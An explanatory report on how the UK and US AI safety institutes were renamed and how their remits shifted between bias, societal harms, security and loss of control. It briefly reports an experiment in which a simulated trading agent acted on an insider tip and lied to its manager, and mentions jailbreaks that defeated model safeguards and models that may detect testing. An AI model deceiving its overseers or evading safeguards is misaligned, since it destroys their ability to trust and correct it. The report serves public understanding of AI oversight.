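# The renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes, and what became of their work

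## What the two institutes were set up to do, and what they did before 2025

An AI safety institute is a government body whose scientists test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and study ways to measure and reduce the risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two within a day of each other in November 2023. The AI Safety Institute in London became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both British names shorten to AISI, so it is safer to call that body "the UK institute" and its American counterpart "the US centre", whatever their names were at the time.

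The argument over the new names is about two kinds of work. Catastrophic-risk work deals with AI-aided biological, chemical and large-scale cyber attacks, and with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Societal-harms work deals with bias, discrimination, misinformation, persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and similar effects on people and institutions. Judging whether a renaming displaced either kind requires knowing how much of it the institutes did before. They did much less work on bias than their launch announcements suggested.

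### The summit and the two launches

Both governments launched their institutes to coincide with the first global AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. The *Third progress report* (2024) by Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, records that 28 signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that AI poses significant risks. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, takes specialists, and the British government had almost none. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had one AI researcher, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

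Britain had begun to fill the gap earlier that year by setting up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. On the summit's second day, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute inside DSIT. Under the founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute took over only the safety research and testing. The ministry's policy staff kept the Taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability.

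Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in London the day before, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency, and tied it to the duties that Biden's order had just given the department (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). That tie matters later because a new president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature.

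Neither the UK institute nor the US centre is a regulator, so they can ask companies to do things but cannot order them to. DSIT wrote that the UK institute would not determine regulation, designate any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. The US centre was to give regulators technical guidance and leave the rules to them. In both countries, the testers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

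### What the founders promised

DSIT gave the UK institute a mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and three functions. It would test advanced AI systems, carry out and sponsor basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. For the early tests DSIT listed four areas, which it expected to expand:

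- dual-use capabilities, meaning help that a model could give to someone planning harm, for instance in cyber crime, biological or chemical science, weapons acquisition or large disinformation campaigns;
- societal impacts, with six entries: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, damage to democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination;
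- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to attackers;
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The British institute's written remit, the subjects ministers told it to work on, included bias and discrimination. They made up two of the six entries under one of the four headings. DSIT also suggested tools for checking training data for bias. The government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the subject more prominence. It promised work on all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI. Critics who accuse the institute of abandoning bias can fairly quote that line.

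DSIT's paper defined two terms that bear on the later dispute over names. It defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating almost any harm from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, and whether to one person or the whole world. It defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them. From the start, DSIT put both in scope and planned to draw on the defence and national security services.

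The American promise was broader in rhetoric and less direct in substance. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris acknowledged that AI-aided cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it is not also existential for a family when biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. By her definition, safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

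The White House fact sheet that accompanied the speech, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), is more specific about who would do what. The US centre would write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and run evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. It would also write technical guidance on algorithmic discrimination, watermarks, privacy and transparency for regulators considering rules or enforcement. The fact sheet does not expressly commit the centre to testing models for bias. The U.S. Department of Commerce's own list of tasks, published the same day, included standards for safety, security and testing, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers, but did not mention discrimination.

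Six months later the centre had a strategy. Its three goals, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and communities around it. None of the goals mentioned a particular harm, catastrophic or social, so a successor could keep all three while working on different subjects. Raimondo also announced a network of safety institutes from allied countries. In the US, the centre ran a consortium that, according to NIST, brought together AI companies, their customers, academics and civil society groups. By the autumn of 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members.

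### What the UK institute did with its remit

By February 2024 the UK institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing. Hogarth set out four areas for it: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. These roughly matched DSIT's four, but the description of societal impacts now covered how people are affected by interacting with AI systems and what tasks they use them for, and no longer named bias or discrimination. In the same report Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead the societal work. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher whom the Taskforce had presented as a research director in October, would not take that role. Hogarth said this was partly because Chowdhury had other projects to pursue, and one appointment is weak evidence of a policy.

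The institute did some work on bias. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published the same week, includes two studies. For the first, researchers repeated a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues on stereotypes in AI-generated images. They gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of image models and took the first twelve pictures from each. The pictures were better but still showed bias. In some cases, the prompt "a poor white person" produced mostly non-white faces.

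The institute designed the second study itself and tried to measure a harm that could cost people money. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, and had a language model recommend a career in the role of a friend. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

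Both studies were part of a set of demonstrations for the politicians and officials at Bletchley Park. The institute said the demonstrations were not meant to present robust research. A year before the renaming, it also wrote that future studies would build on the bias experiments with more realistic users and settings, focusing particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs.

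The summit demonstrations on misuse and autonomy were also rough, but there were more of them and they led to further work. The institute and the security firm Trail of Bits broke cyberattacks into separate tasks and had experts judge how much a language model would help a novice with each. The experts concluded that it would help with a limited number of tasks, but the study had no comparison group of novices working without AI. In-house researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The autonomy demonstrations mostly showed partners' work. Apollo Research, for example, had built a simulated stock-trading agent that acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager.

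After that, the published testing dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risks. The UK AI Safety Institute tested five publicly available models in April 2024 and published the results in May, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The chemistry and biology tests used more than 600 private questions written by experts. In the cyber tests, models solved hacking puzzles set at high-school level but struggled with university-level ones. The institute also tested autonomous behaviour and safeguards, which could be defeated by basic "jailbreaks" (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). The results had no section on societal impacts, although this had been one of the institute's four announced areas since February.

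The societal impacts team did exist, but by October 2024 its subject had moved again. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the team's concerns as whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI advice is safe and beneficial. By then the team had also taken on criminal misuse and "social destabilisation". The institute said it preferred to work on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, in areas where a government has special expertise, and on problems that others were not already studying. Bias fits at least the last two of those criteria poorly, since universities and charities had studied it for years. A month later, in *Our First Year*, the director and the chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported evaluations of 16 models and a particular focus on the "gravest of risks". The programme already covered most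 of what the word "security" might suggest before the word was added to the institute's name.

Societal harms other than bias did receive funding. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers offered up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. This research concerns the risks that arise once hospitals, banks and schools depend on AI, regardless of what a single model can do in a laboratory. The UK government's guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, acknowledges that the institute had so far concentrated on how models themselves could be misused or cause inadvertent harm. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first round was worth £4 million. The UK AI Safety Institute's call for proposals, *Advancing the field of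 systemic AI safety*, invited work on misinformation, critical infrastructure and the labour market, among other things.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications for a grant competition. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winners, each with a grant of up to £200,000, for projects on topics including disinformation during public disorder, risks to workers, AI in court decisions, and privacy in wearable devices. The institute grouped the projects under seven subjects, none of which is bias or discrimination. It opened the competition before it was renamed and announced the winners afterwards, so the renaming did not stop the programme.

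The institute publishes only selected results, because some are sensitive or belong to the companies. So a missing section on bias in the public reports is good evidence about the institute's priorities, but weaker evidence that nobody tested for it.

### The American record and the joint tests

The US centre started more slowly. Its first large success came in August 2024, when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the centre access to major new models before and after public release, and the centre would work closely with the UK institute to suggest ways to make them safer. The agreements were voluntary memoranda that covered capabilities and safety risks in general terms.

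Two joint tests followed within months. The first was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second of OpenAI's o1. British and American staff ran separate but complementary tests and gave the developer their findings before release. The Claude test, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises, had four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test had the first three, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Software development may look out of place in a safety test, but DSIT's 2023 paper had put the use of AI to create more powerful AI under loss of control. The main figures were these, with the best comparison model in brackets:

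| What the testers measured | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: share solved of 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: share solved of "apprentice"-level cyber tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving another AI model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: success on software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
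| UK: success on general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

NIST called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time, and warned that the smaller gaps may fall within the margin of error. The biology results come only from the US institute, because the UK institute withheld its own. Claude scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but sometimes beat them when it had access to bioinformatics software. Both institutes also got past the Claude safeguards they tested, the US institute mostly with publicly available jailbreaks.

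For later comparison, these reports are most useful as a record of which subjects were tested. They contain no tests of bias, persuasion or misinformation. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the centre test o1, and NIST does not mention help from any civil-rights or consumer-protection body. A month earlier, the centre had launched the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies for testing AI risks to national security. American work before 2025 already leaned heavily towards security, although the president had asked for it to cover the full spectrum of risks.

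In a third exercise, in October and November 2024, the two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on standard public benchmarks, one of which covered fourteen languages. NIST said the aim was to learn how to test together rather than to produce new results.

A US baseline for work on bias is hard to establish. The White House had asked for guidance on discrimination, which would not show up in a model test, and NIST's own research on bias predated the centre and was done outside it. Anyone assessing the change fairly has to look at guidance and at the rest of NIST before concluding that the centre had little work on bias to lose.

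### How to judge a change

With this much on record, a reader can compare each body before and after its renaming on five points:

- its stated remit;
- the work it produced, in published tests, research and grants;
- its resources and independence, which include budget, staff, leadership and legal standing;
- its access to models, above all before release;
- where the subjects it gave up have gone.

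When an institute drops a subject, a university programme or another ministry can take it up, and the public is then not obviously worse off.

Each line of work gets one of four verdicts. It is *kept* if it continued at a similar or greater scale, *narrowed* if it continued on fewer questions, *moved* if another body took it up, and *dropped* if it ended and no other body took it up. One institute can receive several verdicts. A single verdict on "safety" as a whole would hide what people disagree about, and the evidence may well support different verdicts for the UK and US institutes.

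A common mistake is to assume that an institute's name describes its work. Under DSIT's 2023 definition, an AI *security* institute would protect models from theft and sabotage and would not work on bioweapons. Whether the renamed institute changed its work in this way can be judged only from its output.

Another mistake is to compare later practice with an earlier promise. Most of the apparent decline in the UK institute's work on bias happened under its old name. By late 2024, it had published no test results on bias since two demonstrations a year earlier. The institute seems to have abandoned bias when it was renamed only if its work in 2025 is compared with the press release of November 2023. That promise still shows what ministers once thought the public was owed, but it should be compared with the later promise, and the institute's 2025 work with its earlier work.

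A final mistake is to blame the renaming for the effects of a change of government. In Britain, Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, seven months before the institute was renamed. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung were still writing about "AI safety", and the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In the United States, Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025 and the centre's name changed in June, so any American work that stopped between those dates stopped before the renaming.

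## What the British announcement of February 2025 changed in the institute's remit

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, renamed the UK institute on Friday 14 February 2025. Four official texts record the decision. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* is that day's press release, and Kyle's *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* is the speech that went with it. On 24 February Kyle (2025) made a written statement to the House of Commons, and in a letter of the same date Kyle (2025) explained the change to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. The press release is the odd one out:

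| | Press release, 14 Feb | Speech, 14 Feb | Statement, 24 Feb | Letter, 24 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal misuse team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defence and cyber partners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing of models from any country, open or closed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | "will not focus on" | "not deciding what counts as" | "does not centre on" deciding what counts as | "will not focus on" |
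| Another home for work on bias | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risks "from the models themselves" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Crime, defence partners and foreign models

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes that threaten British citizens. Kyle's examples were fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the team would look for ways to stop abusers from making abuse images with AI, to support a planned ban on owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. Kyle said in Munich that reports of AI-generated abuse images to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks them, had quadrupled in a year.

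The institute's remit already covered some crime. In 2023 DSIT had listed help with "cyber-criminality" among the things to test for, and the societal impacts team had taken on criminal misuse by October 2024. Kyle added a separate team and a ministry for it to work with. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, describes one of its tests. Researchers and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to make a larger set, gave them to a variety of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only text and single exchanges and that it measured whether a model complies, so it could not show whether the advice would make anyone more capable of committing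 crimes.

The partners were the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. The press release describes these partnerships in the future tense, but Kyle was strengthening ties that existed under the institute's old name. In the letter to Onwurah, he wrote that the institute would "continue" to work with its partners and that its scientists already collaborated closely with the defence laboratory. The UK AI Safety Institute had also reported in May 2024 that its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

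Kyle also told Onwurah that the institute now had instructions to take a leading part in testing open and closed models from every country. Developers of open models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download and run it. In Munich Kyle said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public. Here too the scope changed less than the emphasis. DSIT had included open-source systems from the start, and no founding text limited testing to particular countries. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute said it chose models by their estimated risk, using indicators such as the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. The instruction does matter for access, because testers can examine an open model without its developer's agreement.

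### What Kyle ruled out

The exclusion of bias came in two versions. In the press release and the letter, the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech. In the speech and the statement, Kyle made the narrower claim that the institute's scientists do not currently spend their time *deciding what counts* as bias. The narrower wording would still permit the institute's 2023 study of how a model's career advice changes with the parents' occupations, since a researcher can measure those differences without ruling on which are unfair. Even the broader wording does not strictly forbid work on bias, since an institute can do a little work on a subject that is not its focus, but a research director choosing between two projects would probably still avoid the one on bias.

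It was strange to exclude freedom of speech, because neither DSIT's founding paper nor the institute's test areas of 2024 had included it. Kyle did not say the institute would give up the nearest subjects, disinformation and manipulation. Nor did he say it would give up privacy, psychological effects or damage to democracy, which had been listed with bias and discrimination under "societal impacts" in 2023. The letter's phrase "issues such as bias" could have covered them, but in practice the exclusion was narrower. Two of the six risk areas in the AI Security Institute's later research agenda are "human influence", which covers manipulation and persuasion, and "societal resilience", which covers what happens as AI spreads through the economy and society.

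The press release did not say who would work on bias instead, and the government had not answered that question when Fortune published *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). Ten days later Kyle named two DSIT programmes, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the ministry's work on AI assurance.

### Loss of control stayed in, except in the press release

The press release lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Only its general reference to "the most serious risks posed by the technology" could cover an AI system escaping human control. Some journalists naturally inferred that the institute's focus had changed. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok". MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), a summary for subscribers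 to a regulatory news service, describes the institute as moving beyond "the more existential risks" to monitor fraud and child abuse as well. Both pieces first appeared at 00:01 London time on 14 February, before Kyle had spoken.

Kyle's speech contradicts Meyer's reading. He told the conference that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He also cited a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led that review of the research, and the UK institute provided its secretariat, as Ilott and Leung had written in November.

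The warning reappears in both texts of 24 February. In the statement, Kyle followed it by saying that the institute "will be critical to this mission", which ties the subject to the institute's work. The letter lacks that sentence and introduces the warning with a remark that tomorrow's security risks matter as well as today's. Neither text uses the phrase "loss of control", so a sceptic could call the passage a courtesy to the institute's researchers.

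Later official answers indicate that the institute's remit still included loss of control. In October 2025 Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told the House of Lords that the institute's subjects included "risks from autonomous systems", alongside cyber and chemical-biological risks and criminal misuse. In March 2026 an MP asked how the government defined loss of control. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave no definition but replied that the institute was researching both the abilities that could help AI evade human control and how inclined models are to act against their developers' intentions. "Security" therefore had a much wider meaning than DSIT had given it in 2023, when it meant protecting AI systems from attackers, and now included harm that involved no attacker.

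### Had security "always" been the focus?

Kyle said the new name reflected the team's essential remit and "the priorities that they have always focused on". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start" had been on security. In an interview in Brooksl's report for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle described the renaming as being honest with the public about "the work we're actually doing". As evidence, he cited six or seven months of watching the institute examine models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. He had therefore seen the work first-hand, but for only about half of the institute's fifteen months under its old name.

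The claim holds up fairly well for those months, and the published tests of spring 2024 also support it. The word "always" is harder to defend, because of the launch promise and two statements from 2024. In February 2024 Hogarth described the institute's first major project as "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". Ududec, a member of the institute's staff, told a conference workshop in *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the team had initially built tests for societal impacts as well as for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the ability to act autonomously.

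The societal work was also recent. In October 2024, four months before the renaming, the UK government opened the first round of grants for systemic safety with its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The UK AI Safety Institute described that field as "one key area of focus" in its own call. A month later, Ilott and Leung still listed "the impacts on society" among the things the institute tested for.

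So Kyle's claim is wrong about societal harms as a whole. It is nearly right about bias, because almost everything the institute published on bias came from the demonstrations for the Bletchley summit. Hogarth's version also depends on the wider meaning of "security", because most of what the institute did in its first year was safety by DSIT's 2023 definition.

Kyle's own descriptions of the change are also hard to reconcile. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Axios (2025) the day before, he said the government was "doubling down" on the most serious risks, and in the letter he wrote that the new name brings the institute "into line with public expectations". The descriptions are probably compatible, because the changes were small. None of the four texts announces the closure of a team or the end of a project. Existing teams carried on,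 Kyle added one team and one instruction, and one subject was officially labelled as belonging elsewhere.

### Three ways to read the change

Critics saw the announcement as a cut to the institute's remit. In *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, a Press Association report published by LBC, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the institute's scope. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a downgrade of ethical considerations. They are right about the written remit, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in 2023, before the minister ruled bias out as a focus in 2025.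 Meyer went further and wrote that the institute was no longer monitoring societal risks, but its research agenda shows that this claim is too broad.

In Kyle's reading, the government merely described the institute more accurately. The test record supports this, as does the absence of any closure. But "security" was not obviously a better description of a body that studies persuasion and loss of control, and a minister who only wanted to correct the name had no need to announce what the institute would not do.

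The evidence best fits a third reading, in which the institute had a minor strand of work on bias and let it lapse under the old name before a minister publicly disowned it. This reading resembles Kyle's account but has a different practical consequence. In February 2024 the institute had written that it would build on its bias studies. For the next year an MP or a charity could quote that sentence, or the launch promise, and ask what had become of the work. After February 2025 ministers could reply that bias was no longer the institute's business. The announcement withdrew a public commitment under which very little research was being done.

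The institute kept biological, chemical and cyber risks and loss of control in its remit, and it gained a larger role in fighting crime. Bias left the remit, and whether it moved elsewhere or was dropped depends on what the two DSIT programmes did with it.

### A minister's decision, which another minister can undo

The government set up the UK institute without an Act of Parliament. Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and that the government had published a paper on its functions and scope a week later. The institute has been part of a ministry ever since, so the minister in charge can instruct it to change its name and the subjects it works on. The minister informs Parliament of such a decision in a written statement, and MPs do not vote on it. Onwurah's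 committee received an explanation ten days after the February 2025 announcement.

A later minister could restore the word "safety" or put bias back in the same way, and could also remove loss of control, which is in the remit on no firmer legal basis than the exclusion of bias. A law could fix the remit more securely. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister's reply, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), discussed regulators and did not mention the institute. The executive can also rearrange the institute freely, as the prime minister showed a year later. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on 22 July, announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and that other ministries would take over DSIT's functions.

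### The mission in late 2026

The AI Security Institute's mission, according to its page on the government website, is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The page adds that the institute does research and develops and tests mitigations. The mission statement uses neither "safety" nor "security", whereas in November 2024 Ilott and Leung had promised governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems". In July 2025 Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, told an MP that the institute "was set up" to provide this scientific understanding, although its founding mission was to minimise surprise.

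The AI Security Institute's website still names DSIT as its parent ministry and gives seven examples of the institute's research areas. Three concern loss of control: alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that do not) and autonomy (whether systems could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them). The other four are cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and societal resilience. The absence of bias from this list proves little by itself, because the list also omits biology, chemistry and criminal misuse, which the institute covers elsewhere. The research agenda is better evidence, and its six risk areas do not include bias either.

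In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute would also take a significant role in shaping a shared international understanding of technical standards, ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

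## What the American decisions of 2025 and 2026 changed in the centre's remit

The American change came in four steps over about twenty months, whereas the British one was a single minister's decision. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre a new name and a list of tasks, and that list changed the remit more than any other step. In July the White House added more tasks in its AI Action Plan. The last step was an executive order about vocabulary in September 2026, which changed only the wording of the remit and was followed by the centre's third name.

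### A centre without its order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and three days later signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In a further order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called the Biden policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

The Commerce Department had set up the centre itself and had only tied it to duties in Biden's order, so when the order was revoked, the centre lost those duties but stayed inside NIST. (MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, instead reports that the order created the centre.) The centre also kept making agreements. In February 2025, still under its old name, it began a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The government chose chemistry as the first subject,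 according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### The task list of June 2025

Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June in a Department of Commerce press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It refers to "plans to reform" the institute under Trump's direction and cites no law or executive order. A week later, NIST's acting director, Burkhardt, told the agency's advisory committee about the same plans and said the centre would stay within NIST (*NIST Announcements*, 2025). As in Britain, the head of a department changed the institute on executive authority alone.

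The release gives the centre one general role and six groups of tasks. Some were old, some Lutnick reworded, and some had no precedent in the centre's published work:

| Task in June 2025 | What the centre did or promised before | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI | Ran a consortium of about 280 members and signed agreements with two leading developers | Reworded: a higher rank for an existing role |
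| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Promised guidelines and standards on safety, security and testing | Reworded: "safety" is gone |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 | Old |
| Lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Tested biology, cyber, and software and AI development | Reworded |
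| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | No published work on adversary systems or competition | New |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No published work | New |
| Coordinate tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office | Launched the TRAINS Taskforce in late 2024 | Old |
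| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards | Joined allied governments in a network of safety institutes | New |

All three new tasks concern America's position relative to other countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* highlights the role against foreign regulation as a new international focus. It also reports that the centre had earlier talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies that operate globally. Commercial interests therefore already had a place in its diplomacy under Biden, and Lutnick added opposition to other governments' rules.

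The centre has acted on its two tasks concerning foreign systems, including by testing several Chinese models. These tasks also widened the purpose of its testing, which in 2024 was to find out what harm a model might do. Since June 2025 the centre may also test a model to find out whether America is ahead in AI.

As industry's main contact, the centre gained standing with the companies whose consent it needs. The role also made it a service for them, since developers can now take questions about testing or research to an office in Washington. Lutnick did not say what the centre should do when a test result displeases a company it is meant to serve.

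Lutnick did not mention several subjects from the 2023 announcements, including guidance on discrimination and standards for authenticating AI-generated content, though he did not reject them either. According to Nextgov, the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was still emphasising watermarks in March 2024. The release uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

### "Censorship and regulations"

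The release's best-known sentence is hard to reconcile with its task list. Lutnick wrote that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that commercial systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He used "standards" first for something that would no longer limit companies and then for something their products would have to meet.

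The complaint misdescribed the centre, which was never a regulator. If it had a real target, that was probably the Biden administration's wider AI policy, including its guidance on misinformation and discrimination, rather than the work of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or pathogens. Lutnick ordered more of that testing a few lines later.

Reporters gave the list of tasks more weight than the rhetoric. Nextgov expected the centre to continue its guidance, testing and evaluations under a lighter approach to regulation. MeriTalk reported that the rebranding would not abandon safety concerns, which goes a little further than the text, which refers only to security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, also welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, took the tasks as evidence that the administration understood that "innovation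 and security must go hand in hand". He had a reason to be generous, because in the same statement he asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. Still, the list supports him on security, because a manager could plan a year's work from it, though not from the sentence about censorship.

However, that sentence may have affected what the list leaves open. An official who wanted to propose work on misinformation, for example, would know how the secretary was likely to describe it.

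### What "demonstrable" may exclude

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable risks". The phrase probably covers any risk for which testers can measure an ability that would make the harm more likely. Limiting it to risks that have already caused harm would rule out one of his own examples, since the world had not seen an AI-aided biological attack.

One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that came out of the partnership with Scale. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects, such as molecular design and synthesis, that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop reports that the models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. The results demonstrate knowledge and weak safeguards, but nobody made a weapon, so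 readers have to infer the risk.

On this reading, "demonstrable" does not exclude bias, because the UK institute had demonstrated bias in 2023 with its study of career advice. The rest of Lutnick's sentence excludes bias by limiting these tests to capabilities that may pose risks to *national security*. That condition also excludes emotional reliance on chatbots and most of the other societal harms.

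Loss of control is harder to test for, because demonstrating its worst form would itself be the disaster. Researchers can stage a harmless version in a sealed test environment, but the model might behave differently outside it, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Testers can more easily measure capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself, get around monitoring or improve another AI model.

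The US centre measured the last of these abilities in 2024, when it tested Claude and o1. Those tests covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development. Lutnick's three examples include biology and cyber but leave out software and AI development. He introduced them with "such as", so the omission is a sign of priorities and not a ban. But all three examples involve a person using AI to attack someone.

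The wording leaves another gap because the task covers only *capabilities*, while loss of control also depends on inclinations. A model may be able to deceive its operators and never do so. The only one of Lutnick's tasks that mentions how AI systems behave is the search for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", and it applies to adversaries' systems. Read literally, the list has the centre check whether a Chinese model works secretly against its users but not whether an American model does. That reading may be too strict for a press release, but the UK institute studies both abilities and inclinations, and Lutnick's list contains no equivalent.

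### What the Action Plan added

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan is a policy paper that recommends actions, but NIST treats these as instructions and writes that Trump "tasked" the centre through the plan. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a later White House summary, describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations", though for the centre it mostly meant more testing.

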